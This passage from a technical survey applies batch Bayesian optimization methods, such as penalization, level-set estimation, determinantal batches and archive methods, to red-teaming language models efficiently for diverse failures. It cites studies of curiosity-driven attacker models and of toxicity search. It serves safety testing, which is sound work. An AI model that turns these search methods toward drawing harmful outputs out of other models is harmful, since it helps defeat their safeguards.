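One remedy is to keep the penalties. If there is no noise, the threshold penalizer becomes a step function once A's score is known, equal to 0 within |f(A) − λ|/L = 0.15 of A and 1 beyond it. B stays excluded for the rest of the search. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) builds a search method on this idea for systems where each run takes a lot of computing. The method divides the input space into cubes and tests the center of each. If the score there differs from the threshold by more than L times half the cube's side, with distance measured as the largest difference in any one input, the whole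 cube fails or the whole cube passes. The method then splits only the uncertain cubes and repeats.

The method needs a known upper limit on L, and the number of tests it requires grows steeply with the number of inputs. Halving the error bound takes about twice as many tests with two inputs and about 1,000 times as many with eleven. Bernard and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better rate under their assumptions. A red team cannot realistically cover the whole space of prompts this way, but it can still use the exclusion zones to avoid testing the same places again.

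Penalties that last across rounds also preserve mistakes. If a noisy judge gives 0 to a response that deserved 1, the step rule excludes everything within 0.25 of that probe, including the failure. It is safer to recompute the penalizer after each round from the surrogate's updated μ and σ at the tested probe, so that later results can shrink an excluded zone that was too large.

Other lasting penalties don't use L. *Cross-validation based adaptive sampling for Gaussian process models* (2020) multiplies the acquisition function by 1 minus the modeled correlation with each point already tested or in the current batch. With the radial basis function kernel, that factor would be 0.39 at one lengthscale from a point and 0.86 at two. The factor depends only on where the points are, so at a given distance, a harmless probe and a severe failure reduce the acquisition function equally.

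Constraint active search uses a fixed radius. According to *Achieving Diversity in Objective Space for Sample-efficient Search of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023), Malkomes and colleagues proposed it for finding many satisfactory designs instead of the best one. In red-teaming, "satisfactory" would mean that the target model fails. *Bayesian Active Search on Parameter Space* (2024), which applies the method to particle physics, gives the quantity to increase:

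u = Vol(N ∩ S)

Here S is the satisfactory region, N is the set of all inputs within a distance r of any tested point, and Vol means volume. Each new probe goes where the expected gain in u is largest. Inputs within r of an earlier probe add nothing further to u, in any round.

The choice of r sets how far apart two failures must be to count as different. If A, B and C lie on a line and each candidate's failure probability is constant over its neighborhood, then with r = 0.15, B adds a length of 0.12 to what A covers, and C adds 0.30. Multiplying by the probabilities gives expected gains of 0.11 for B and 0.18 for C, so C comes next. With r = 0.05 the neighborhoods no longer overlap, and B comes next because its expected gain is 0.09 and C's is 0.06. The advantage over a radius based on L is that a team can choose r by looking at pairs of prompts and deciding when two failures are far enough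 apart to deserve separate reports.

Distance between prompts may be the wrong thing to measure, since two very different prompts can draw out the same bad response. *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026) measures coverage of the outcomes instead of the inputs. This is useful when a judge scores each kind of harm separately. With a single failure score, it would only collect responses that differ in how bad they are.

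### Mapping the threshold

Level-set estimation changes the acquisition function instead of adding a penalty. The goal is to find, with as few tests as possible, where a function is above or below a threshold. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) states the problem for a fixed list of candidates, which in red-teaming would be a prompt pool. The method sorts each candidate into an upper, lower or undetermined set.

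Bryan, Nichol and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, compared several ways of choosing the next test and used the approach to find confidence intervals for seven cosmological parameters. Their straddle rule combines uncertainty with closeness to the threshold. In the form given by Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, it is

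straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − λ|

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) added the use of confidence intervals from earlier rounds. In each round, the method computes an interval for every undetermined input, μ plus or minus a multiple of σ, and keeps only the part that overlaps with all of that input's earlier intervals. An input leaves the undetermined set once its remaining interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. The method next tests the most ambiguous input, the one whose interval extends well past the threshold on both sides.

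This method needs no separate penalties to avoid returning to old regions, because inputs it has classified stay classified. It also needs no Lipschitz constant, since the kernel determines how far each result influences predictions at other inputs. It is therefore the more natural choice for a team that trusts its Gaussian process. A lasting threshold penalty is easier to add to a system that already uses local penalization, and it lets the team keep an acquisition function that favors failures.

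Level-set estimation does not favor failures. The straddle value is −0.10 for probe A, which has a 99.9% chance of failing, and 0.19 for probe W, which has a 16% chance. The rule therefore selects W over A, because A's result is already almost certain. This is sensible for drawing a map, but a developer usually wants actual transcripts of failures, so a team using this rule would need to set aside some probes to confirm the regions on the map.

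*Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) comes closer to what a red team needs. Its rule picks the test expected to most increase the volume of inputs that are above the threshold with high probability. This favors a large area of confirmed failure over an accurate boundary, so it may also favor extending one big failure region over finding a small new one. Huang and colleagues also treat failure discovery as a search for inputs above a threshold, using their own acquisition rule.

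*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) also warns that rules that test wherever the classification is least certain can get stuck on inputs with scores almost exactly at the threshold. More testing makes the estimate of such a score more precise without showing which side of the threshold it is on. In red-teaming, a search could get stuck this way on a prompt that makes the model fail about half the time, if each test is scored 0 or 1 and the threshold λ is 0.5.

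Without a further step, parallel testers would all choose the same ambiguous input. Betti and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to update σ after each choice as if the test had already taken place and leave μ unchanged until the results arrive. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (Cole, Gramacy and colleagues, 2021) does the same with a rule that favors inputs with a failure probability near one half. In an example with two inputs, the paper compares the boundary estimated from five points chosen in one batch with the boundary from five points chosen in sequence. The batch points stayed closer to the old estimate of the boundary, but both sets produced similar boundaries that fit the true one well.

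### Regions that penalties miss or count twice

Failure is certain within the threshold radius, but a failure region can extend much farther. If scores around A fall by 0.2 per unit of distance instead of the maximum of 2, the region reaches 1.5 from A, ten times the radius. C would then be inside it, and two testers would report failures from the same region. A team can check whether A and C share a region by testing prompts between them. If the model fails on all of them, A and C are probably in the same region. If it passes on one, that suggests two regions, although they could still connect by another route.

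As with the original penalty, underestimating L makes the radius too large. Around W, an estimate of 0.5 instead of 2 widens the expected threshold radius from 0.10 to 0.40, which could cover an entire failure region. Mistakes around known failures are less serious, since the team is already looking there. When L is in doubt, the team can reasonably use a larger value around passing probes than around failing ones.

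Changing the penalty cannot make up for a surrogate that wrongly rules out a failure region. A penalizer is at most 1, so it can lower the value of other inputs but never raise the value of inputs in that region. Suppose the surrogate wrongly predicts a score of 0.1 somewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the predicted probability of failure there is less than one in a trillion, and testers will try almost any other input first. Level-set estimation has the same problem, since it would place those inputs in the lower set with high confidence.

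Cole and colleagues tested surrogates on a function with three inputs and six separate failure regions. Gaussian processes fitted to 200 evenly spread points often missed some of the regions. With 30 spread points and 170 chosen by their rule, the surrogate correctly identified most of the failing inputs. Before each choice, their method draws a small random set of candidates across the whole space and improves only the best of them. Cole and colleagues attribute part of the method's robustness to this randomness, which can help it recover when the surrogate is overconfident about a boundary in the wrong place.

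A red team can leave some of the search to chance by reserving part of every batch for prompts drawn at random from the pool, or for testers' own hunches. Random draws often miss small regions. A hundred draws have a 63% chance of hitting a region that makes up 1% of the pool, but only about a 10% chance if it makes up 0.1%.

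## Other ways to keep parallel probes apart

Random draws spread a batch of probes without using the surrogate. Several alternatives to local penalization use the Gaussian process to measure how much two probes overlap, so the team doesn't have to estimate a Lipschitz constant. Others record what has already been found and choose new probes away from it.

### Inventing the missing results

A team can choose each probe in a batch as if the earlier ones already had scores. It picks the first probe, x₁, as usual, makes up a score ỹ for it, updates the Gaussian process with ỹ, and picks the next probe from the new predictions. The team repeats this until the batch is full, then runs all the probes and replaces the made-up scores with real ones.

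Nagaswetha and Pathak give the update. With cov(x, x₁) for the covariance between the prediction errors at x and x₁, and s² for the noise variance,

μ′(x) = μ(x) + cov(x, x₁) · (ỹ − μ(x₁)) / (σ²(x₁) + s²)

σ′²(x) = σ²(x) − cov(x, x₁)² / (σ²(x₁) + s²)

The value of the invented score, like that of a real one, affects only the predicted mean. Kriging believer sets ỹ to the predicted mean μ(x₁), which leaves every predicted mean unchanged. (Kriging is an older name for prediction with a Gaussian process.) Constant liar uses a fixed value, such as the best or worst score so far. A low value lowers the predictions around x₁ and sends the next tester farther away.

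An invented result multiplies σ at distance d from its probe by √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), assuming a radial basis function kernel with lengthscale ℓ, no noise and no earlier results nearby. This factor is 0 at the probe, 0.47 at half a lengthscale, 0.80 at one lengthscale and 0.99 at two.

In the earlier example with four candidates in a line, Kriging believer picks the same probes as a sequential tester whose scores all exactly match the predictions. It therefore avoids the mistake local penalization made there with expected improvement.

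GP-BUCB, an algorithm by Desautels, Krause and Burdick, applies the same update to the upper confidence bound. It has a guarantee that local penalization lacks. Nagaswetha and Pathak explain that its average shortfall from the maximum provably tends to zero over a long search if the invented results within each batch carry limited information.

When the goal is to find many failures, inventing results can give every tester the same probe. Nagaswetha and Pathak prove that the method gives each tester a different probe, but the proof requires an acquisition function that never falls when σ rises. They say the probability of improvement meets this condition, but it does so only where the predicted mean is below the target. Suppose the acquisition function is the probability of failure, and probe A has a predicted score of 0.8 against a threshold of 0.5. Inventing a score of 0.8 for A removes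 the remaining uncertainty, so its probability of failure rises from 0.999 to 1, and every tester in the batch gets A. A team that invents results should use an acquisition function that rewards uncertainty, such as the upper confidence bound or the straddle rule.

The method also depends on the type of surrogate. Nagaswetha and Pathak built batches of two and three with a fixed optimizer, so that any spread had to come from the surrogate. The Gaussian process separated the probes, while a group of neural networks and a random forest each put them all in the same place. Retraining the neural networks after each invented score restored the spread but took about 15 times as long as updating the Gaussian process. That extra time matters little when a probe takes an hour of an expert's time. Retraining did not help the random forest, probably because one invented score has little effect on an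 average over 200 trees.

### Scoring the batch as a whole

Instead of adding probes one at a time, a team can look for the best set. Joint expected improvement is the average amount by which the highest score in the batch would beat the best score so far:

qEI(x₁, …, x_q) = E[ max(0, highest of y₁, …, y_q − best) ]

This average usually has no convenient formula, so programs estimate it. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026), a paper on drug design, describes the usual procedure. The program draws thousands of possible sets of scores for the batch from the Gaussian process. In each draw, it takes the highest score, subtracts the best score found so far and counts any negative result as zero. Then it averages the results.

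Because the draws are joint, the scores of similar probes rise and fall together, so the batch spreads out because a similar probe adds less expected improvement. Suppose two probes each have a predicted score equal to the best so far and a standard deviation of 1. Either one alone has an expected improvement of 0.40. Adding the second raises this to 0.68 if the two are unrelated, but only to 0.49 if they are close neighbors with a correlation of 0.9. If the second is an exact copy and there is no noise, the expected improvement stays at 0.40.

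The drawback is that there are too many possible batches for any program to check them all. A pool of 10,000 prompts contains about 8 × 10¹⁷ different batches of five. González and colleagues say that such methods are well founded in theory but scale poorly with the number of inputs and the size of the batch. According to *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026), choosing probes one after another, as local penalization does, can take less computing but doesn't guarantee the best possible batch.

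Late in a search, the expected improvement is so close to zero almost everywhere that a computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the optimizer no slope to follow. Current software therefore uses a smoothed logarithm of the joint expected improvement.

Joint expected improvement is the wrong objective for a red team that wants many different failures, because only the highest score in the batch matters. A batch that finds five unrelated failures scoring 7 is worth no more than one that finds a single 7.

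### Letting chance separate the testers

Thompson sampling gives each tester a different guess about the whole score function. For a pool of prompts, the program draws scores for all the prompts jointly from the surrogate, so similar prompts get similar scores. The tester takes the prompt with the highest drawn score, and the next tester gets a new draw. The testers don't need to coordinate, and only the surrogate needs tuning.

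Alvi and colleagues point out that the spread comes entirely from the surrogate's uncertainty. When the Gaussian process has little uncertainty, its draws are similar and the testers get similar probes. Suppose a pool contains only probe A, with a predicted score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and probe W, with a predicted score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If their scores are independent, W scores higher in only 1.3% of draws, so there is a 94% chance that all five members of a team get A.

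### Determinants

A determinantal point process chooses a batch at random and favors batches whose members differ from one another. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the table of kernel values between its members. For two probes the table is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | v | k |
| x₂ | k | v |

and its determinant is v² − k². With v = 1 and the radial basis function kernel, this equals 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). It is 0 for two copies of the same prompt, 0.22 for prompts half a lengthscale apart, 0.63 at one lengthscale and 0.98 at two. So a pair one lengthscale apart is almost three times as likely as a pair half a lengthscale apart.

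The determinant can also be written as v · (v − k²/v), which is the variance at the first probe times the variance left at the second after a noiseless result at the first. A program that builds a batch by always adding the prompt that raises the determinant most is therefore picking the most uncertain prompt after each invented result. Nagaswetha and Pathak place these two closely related methods on one spectrum with local penalization.

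On its own, the determinant ignores how likely a prompt is to cause a failure. The usual remedy is to give each prompt a quality q and multiply each kernel value by the qualities of both prompts, which turns the two-probe determinant into

q₁² q₂² (v² − k²)

The candidates A, B and C from the threshold example have failure probabilities of 0.999, 0.90 and 0.60, which serve as their qualities here. If they lie on a line and the lengthscale is 0.26, the determinant is 0.16 for A and B, 0.28 for B and C, and 0.36 for A and C. A and C have the largest determinant, so they are the preferred pair, as they were with the threshold penalizer, but this method doesn't require an estimate of L. Some Bayesian red-teaming methods already use determinants to choose their batches.

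### Which method finds the maximum fastest

González and colleagues compared ten batch methods on the gSobol function, a standard test problem with a minimum of 0, so lower results are better. They used 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and batches of 5, 10 and 20, repeated each run 20 times, and gave every method 1, 5 or 10 minutes, depending on the dimension. The table gives the average best value for 5 and 10 dimensions. "Random filling" chooses the first probe with the acquisition function and the rest at random.

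| Dimensions, batch size | Penalized UCB | Penalized EI | Random filling, UCB | Random filling, EI | Invented results, UCB | GP-BUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10.85 | 11.85 | 10.59 | 9.19 | 11.77 | 6.01 |
| 5, 10 | 1.88 | 3.88 | 2.20 | 1.74 | 11.66 | 3.77 |
| 5, 20 | 1.44 | 6.53 | 2.76 | 2.18 | 10.86 | 2.53 |
| 10, 5 | 1,194 | 1,881 | 1,825 | 690.5 | 1,412 | 2,098 |
| 10, 10 | 100.4 | 1,042 | 1,149 | 200.9 | 1,725 | 857.8 |
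| 10, 20 | 20.75 | 1,249 | 385.9 | 639.4 | 2,231 | 1,656 |

González and colleagues report that the penalized upper confidence bound was best in 5 of the 9 settings. In their published averages, it was best in only 4, including one tie, because random filling with expected improvement did slightly better at 5 dimensions and batches of 10. The penalized bound's advantage was largest in the hardest setting, 10 dimensions and batches of 20, where it reached 20.75 and the best random filling reached 385.9.

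Penalized expected improvement did much worse. Random filling with expected improvement beat it in eight of the nine settings, but results varied so much between repeats that some of these differences could be due to chance. The poor results fit the four-candidate example, in which the penalty around a promising probe was too narrow to keep the second tester away. A team that uses local penalization should pair it with the upper confidence bound.

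The time limit makes these results harder to interpret. A method with fast code could test more points before time ran out, whereas a red team usually runs out of probes or expert hours first. Joint expected improvement did not finish a single batch of 20 in 2 or 5 dimensions. The code for GP-BUCB and two other competing methods searched a fixed grid, which is quick but imprecise. GP-BUCB's standard deviation was 0.00 in every setting with 5 or 10 dimensions, so its repeated runs apparently all ended at the same grid point.

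A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to red-teaming. González and colleagues tuned three settings of a machine-learning model on a large dataset, where testing a combination of settings took far longer than choosing one. Random filling, invented results and local penalization performed about equally well, and all beat a sequential search because they ran tests in parallel.

Alvi and colleagues counted steps instead of minutes. They ran eight tasks with 2 to 16 parallel workers, 30 times each, and gave each worker a new point as soon as it was free. They measured the logarithm of the regret, which is the gap between the best value found and the true optimum, so lower is again better. These are their results on two of the tasks with 16 workers.

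| Task and number of steps | Original penalizer | Hard penalizer, local L | Kriging believer | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 10 dimensions, 50 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Ackley, 10 dimensions, 100 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.44 | −0.02 |
| Matérn, 2 dimensions, 50 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Matérn, 2 dimensions, 100 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Penalization did best on the Ackley function, which has one sharp peak among many small ripples. Thompson sampling made no measurable progress there between steps 50 and 100. On the Matérn task, Kriging believer came first, though its lead over the hard penalizer was well within the noise. The original penalizer did clearly worse, even compared with Thompson sampling.

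For the Matérn task, Alvi and colleagues drew the functions from a Gaussian process with the same kind of kernel as the surrogate. This match should favor Kriging believer, which relies entirely on the kernel. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because penalization was slightly ahead on a six-dimensional version. If the match matters, Kriging believer is unlikely to have the same advantage on text.

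More recent comparisons disagree about how well invented results work compared with local penalization. Nagaswetha and Pathak found that invented results matched or beat penalization and did about as well as joint expected improvement. But their batches contained only two or three points, and González and colleagues saw the largest gains from penalization with batches of 10 and 20. In *Choosing a suitable acquisition function for batch Bayesian optimization*, Mia, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that penalization had outperformed both constant liar and Kriging believer in their experience.

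Mia and colleagues then compared the penalized upper confidence bound with joint methods in six dimensions, using batches of four and 99 sets of starting points. On an Ackley function whose central peak filled about 0.08% of the space, the penalized rule ended with an average error of 1.7% of the function's range, compared with 2.6% for a joint version of the upper confidence bound and 56% for joint expected improvement. When they added noise to the Hartmann function, all the joint methods improved faster than penalization and depended less on the starting points. This result matters more for red-teaming than the noiseless one because judges are noisy.

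Their explanation for the Ackley result points to a risk in using local penalization to look for many failures. They write that once one point lands on the peak, local penalization concentrates the following probes there, while the joint method may send one probe to the peak and scatter the others. Concentrating the probes gave a more accurate picture of the peak, but they suggest that scattering them may have given a better picture of the rest of the function.

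These researchers all judged a method by the best value it found, and none counted how many separate optima it reached. This matters for the Hartmann function, which has a true maximum of 3.32 and a second peak of 3.20 located far away from it. Mia and colleagues treat a search that ends at the second peak as stuck at a false maximum. For a red team, the two peaks would be different failures of nearly equal severity, and the best search would find both.

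### Ranked searches with a minimum distance

*Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization* (Maus, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOT, a method that searches for a ranked list of M solutions at once. The first is the best input overall, and each later one is the best input that is at least a distance τ from every solution above it on the list.

ROBOT runs M local searches in parallel, one for each place on the list. Each search stays inside a trust region, a box around the best point it currently holds. The box doubles in size after several successes in a row and halves after several failures. Each round goes as follows:

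1. The top-ranked search chooses a probe anywhere in its box, normally by Thompson sampling.
2. The next search discards every candidate in its own box that is closer than τ to that probe, and chooses from the rest.
3. Each lower-ranked search does the same, keeping its distance from all the probes chosen above it. If it has no candidates left, it sits out the round.
4. After the results come in, ROBOT re-sorts everything tested so far. The first box moves to the best point, the second to the best point at least τ away from that, and so on.

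All the searches share one surrogate, so results from one inform the others. Each search looks for improvements on its own best score rather than the best score overall. This suits red-teaming with capped scores, because after one search finds a 10 out of 10, the others can still improve on their own 6s and 7s.

The team can also choose its own measure of distance. For molecules, Maus and colleagues used a standard measure of chemical similarity. A red team could ask a judge model whether two prompts test the same weakness. The judge's answer would have to depend on the prompts alone, because ROBOT checks the distance before anyone has seen the target model's response.

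Maus and colleagues measured the average score of the best M solutions that satisfied the distance rule. This is much closer to a red team's goal than the single best value. In a simulated rover task with 60 inputs, ROBOT found three distinct and about equally good routes around the obstacles, and it found the best one as quickly as a search for a single route did. Searching for 50 different molecules only slightly delayed finding the best one.

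The results were less favorable for a lunar lander, where ROBOT had to find 20 different control policies. Maus and colleagues report a slowdown by a factor of 3 in one sentence and roughly 6 in another, both far below 20. The variety did make voting more reliable. When the 20 policies voted on every move, the lander never crashed in 200 new environments, whereas a vote among policies from 20 independent searches sometimes failed badly.

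*Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions* (Perera, Neumann and Neumann, 2025) replaces the parallel searches with a series of single ones. Each search must stay at least τ away from the solutions already found. In one version, each search finishes before the next begins. In the other, the searches take turns and share their best solutions after each turn.

Perera and colleagues tested both versions against ROBOT on 24 standard functions, with 30 runs per setting. The goal was to find ten solutions, with a budget of 1,300 evaluations in 3 dimensions and 3,000 in 20. They report that with τ = 1, the new methods beat ROBOT on 22 of 24 functions in both 10 and 20 dimensions. In 2 dimensions, ROBOT was significantly better than both versions on 10 functions.

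ROBOT's standard deviation is 0.00 in every setting, which suggests that its 30 runs were copies of a single run, so the significance tests mean little. The minimum distance was also very small for the larger spaces. Opposite corners of the 20-dimensional search space are about 45 apart, so ten solutions can easily be 1 apart and still sit on the same peak. In 10 and 20 dimensions, ROBOT's averages are the same for τ = 0.1 and τ = 1 on many functions, so the distance rule apparently had no effect there. The comparison therefore mainly shows which method optimizes better with a small budget.

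Function 23, which is very rugged and has good solutions scattered across the space, resembles the red-teaming problem more closely. ROBOT beat both new methods there in 3, 10 and 20 dimensions, though by small margins. The successor is also a poor fit for parallel teams because its rule keeps new probes away from solutions found by other searches, but not from other probes in the same batch.

### Keeping the best input in each category

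An archive method divides the possible inputs into categories and keeps the best input found in each. MAP-Elites, the best-known version, repeatedly takes an input from the archive, changes it, tests the result and assigns it to a category. The new input replaces the one stored there only if it scores higher. A severe failure in one category therefore cannot displace a milder one in another, and this separation lasts for the whole search, unlike a penalty that disappears after each batch.

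Maus and colleagues compared ROBOT with a version of MAP-Elites. On the lunar lander, MAP-Elites improved faster at first, but ROBOT eventually overtook it. MAP-Elites made no progress when the task was to find five very different molecules. This version defined its categories by distance between inputs, which is a poor guide to whether two molecules are chemically different.

Rainbow Teaming applied archives to prompts in 2024. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) forms the categories automatically. Its system groups prompts into "species" using a distance weighted 70% on difference in meaning and 30% on difference in an automatic classifier's ratings of the responses. Each species keeps its 25 highest-scoring prompts, and prompts that fit no species go into a reserve from which new species can form. The system merges species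 that grow too similar and stops using queries on any species that has not improved for seven generations.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with 100 starting questions, 50 generations and five runs. The highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. With a failure threshold of 0.5, the search without species would have found no failures. The species version also covered more topics and ended each run with 12 to 28 species. The typical prompt did not score higher with species, since the top 5% began at about 0.30 in both versions.

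This result is encouraging because keeping several groups led to more severe and more varied failures. But the experiment was small, with one target model and one classifier. Shelar and Desell also selected prompts differently for the two topic counts. They included the weaker prompts for the plain search, but only the top prompts and the reserve for the version with species. They did not compare their learned species with a fixed set of categories.

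Fixed categories are convenient for human teams because a manager can assign one to each tester without a surrogate or an embedding. But a failure that nobody anticipated has no category of its own, so a more severe failure of a familiar kind may displace it.

### Rewarding an attacker for novelty

Some automated red-teamers are language models trained by rewarding each probe they write according to the failure score of the response. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that this produces little variety because, once the attacker finds a few prompts that work, training reinforces them and nothing in the reward favors looking for others.

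They added a bonus for randomness and two bonuses for novelty. One novelty bonus falls when a prompt shares short runs of words with earlier prompts. The other falls when its meaning is similar:

B(x) = −Σ cos(e(x), e(x′))

Here e(x) is the embedding of the prompt x, cos is the cosine similarity (1 for embeddings that point in the same direction), and the sum runs over all earlier prompts x′. Each exact repeat of a prompt lowers the bonus for the next repeat by 1, so the reward for a successful prompt shrinks each time until the attacker does better by trying something else.

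Hong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model as the attacker. Against another GPT-2 model, the novelty bonuses made its prompts much more varied without reducing the share of toxic responses. Against models that follow instructions, such as Dolly-7B, the bonuses increased both the variety of prompts and the share of toxic responses. An alternative that rewarded variety in the target model's responses did not make the prompts more varied. These models are old, although the method also drew toxic responses from a version of Llama 2 with heavy safety training.

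The novelty bonus works like a lasting penalty around every earlier prompt, but Hong and colleagues add it to the reward, whereas a local penalizer multiplies the acquisition function. A high enough failure score can therefore outweigh the novelty bonus, and the attacker may keep returning to a severe failure if the bonus has too little weight. The bonus also doesn't depend on earlier results, so a prompt that drew a harmless response discourages similar prompts as strongly as one that exposed a serious failure.

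## Abrupt changes between similar prompts

Novelty bonuses, determinants and local penalizers all treat prompts with similar embeddings as near-duplicates. Local penalization relies on this most heavily, because it also assumes a limit, L, on how much scores can change per unit of distance. González and colleagues made that assumption for functions of continuous inputs, but prompts are discrete, and changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer.

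### One pair can shrink every radius

In a finite prompt pool, a valid L always exists as long as no two prompts share an embedding. The smallest one is the steepest slope between any two prompts:

L = max |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

Two prompts can share an embedding if the embedding model cuts off long inputs. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, had to cut 13 long prompts to their first 8,191 tokens. If two prompts differ only after the cut and score differently, no Lipschitz constant L is large enough to account for the difference.

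Even a finite L can be too large to be useful. If two prompts are 0.05 apart and score 0 and 1, L must be at least 1/0.05 = 20. The original exclusion radius is (M − f)/L, so with scores between 0 and 1, no probe in the pool can have a radius above 0.05. The threshold radius, with λ = 0.5, cannot exceed 0.025. If the steepest slope among the other pairs were 2, a harmless probe would have an exclusion radius of 0.5 without this pair. A pool of 10,000 prompts contains about 50 million pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough to cut that radius to a tenth.

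### A smooth surrogate can miss the jump

A real team would probably make the opposite mistake and set L too low. It doesn't know all the scores, so it estimates L from the steepest slope of the surrogate's predicted mean. If it has tested only one of the two prompts, the data won't show the jump.

Testing both may not help either. Suppose they are the only data, and the Gaussian process has a radial basis function kernel with a lengthscale of 0.5, a prior mean of 0.5, a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2. It then predicts 0.485 for the prompt that scored 0 and 0.515 for the one that scored 1, attributing nearly all of the difference to noise. The steepest slope of the predicted mean is 0.61, compared with 20 if the model had no noise.

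At L = 0.61, a probe with a predicted score of 0 has an expected exclusion radius of 1.65, which is 33 times too large. The penalty then steers testers away from the failure at distance 0.05 and from many other prompts.

L has to cover even the steepest pair of prompts, so a typical slope is a poor estimate of it. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) measured how the expected value of continuing a text changes with a model's probabilities for the next token. A line fitted to all the measurements had a slope of about 0.04, but 5% of the local slopes were above 1.5. The distances are between probability distributions, so the numbers don't apply to prompts, but a typical slope between prompts could understate L in the same way.

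González and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process also gives the variance of the slope, which could show where another test would improve the estimate of L. A red team could get similar information by testing close rewordings of prompts it has already tried. If two similar prompts get very different scores, the cause could be the wording, a pass-or-fail judge that turns a small difference between responses into a 0 and a 1, or random variation in the target model's responses.

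### Random responses and pass-or-fail scores

Chance alone causes many abrupt changes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times each. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label, although their wording never changed.

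The flips were more common at higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Across five runs, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. The judge caused some of the flips by giving different labels to identical responses. It did this for 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times, and for 1 of the 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1.

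Pass-or-fail scoring hides some changes and exaggerates others. With partial answers as a third label, 24.9% of prompts changed label, averaged over the models. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced this to 11.4%, and counting them as failures reduced it to 17.8%. Every remaining change is a jump between 0 and 1, whereas a move from refusal to partial answer would be half as large on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

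Repeated sampling deals with both problems. The team runs a prompt n times and uses the share of runs that fail as its score. If the true failure rate is p, the standard error of this estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.3, this is 0.145 with 10 samples and 0.046 with 100. The table shows how this affects the estimated slope between two prompts that are 0.05 apart. Both fail 30% of the time, so the true slope is 0.

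| Samples per prompt | Standard error | Typical gap between the two estimates | Apparent slope | Prompts tested with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.65 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.20 | 4.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 10 |

Even with 100 samples per prompt, sampling error alone would produce an apparent slope of 1.3, so a team shouldn't estimate L from the raw differences between very close prompts without allowing for noise.

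A failure rate can also change smoothly even where individual responses change abruptly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues this for small changes to a model's weights. If the token probabilities change smoothly, so does the rate of unsafe responses under random sampling. A model that always picks the most probable token, however, can suddenly switch to a different output. According to the paper, the rate can still change steeply. Prompts can't change by arbitrarily small amounts as weights can, but the argument is still a reason to sample at the temperature people use instead of at 0.

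Most prompts don't need 100 samples. More than half of Larsen's prompts got the same label in all 20 runs on Llama 3.1. At temperature 1, the majority label from three runs matched the majority from five runs 94.8% of the time, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the three runs were among the five. A team could run each prompt three times and repeat only those with mixed results. But it would miss many rare failures, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three runs.

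### A surrogate for passes and failures

The standard Gaussian process treats each score as f(x) plus normally distributed noise. Huang and colleagues use this model even though their experimental scores are 0s and 1s. *BayesAME* (2026), a paper on efficient model testing, notes that a Gaussian model gives some probability to impossible scores. For example, a prediction of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1 implies a 31% chance of a negative score. The paper also notes that the model performed well in practice.

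A Bernoulli likelihood fits pass-or-fail results better. The Gaussian process models a hidden quantity h(x) that can take any value, and a prompt fails with probability Φ(h(x)). If h has predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the predicted failure probability is

Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

With μ = 1, the prediction is 0.84 if σ = 0 and 0.76 if σ = 1, so uncertainty pulls it toward one half. The model also accounts for results varying most at prompts that fail about half the time.

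The drawback is that the convenient formulas for updating a Gaussian process no longer hold exactly. The remaining uncertainty now depends on whether the probe passes or fails, so a team can't work it out in advance. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) found exact formulas, given the surrogate's current predictions, for the probability that any other input is above or below the threshold after a pass or a failure at the probe. They used these formulas to choose tests by their effect on the whole map. This worked well on standard test functions and in an experiment on human vision, but they did not try it on text.

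Their formulas could also replace the threshold penalizer. That penalizer assumes that a result reveals f(xⱼ), but one failure doesn't show whether a prompt fails 5% or 95% of the time. The formulas give the amount a pass or a failure would change the predictions for neighboring prompts, without using L.

For continuous scores between 0 and 1, *BayesAME* instead suggests the logit transformation, ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale to cover all real numbers. The logit is infinite at exactly 0 or 1, so a team with 0 failures in 10 runs would have to adjust the rate slightly first.

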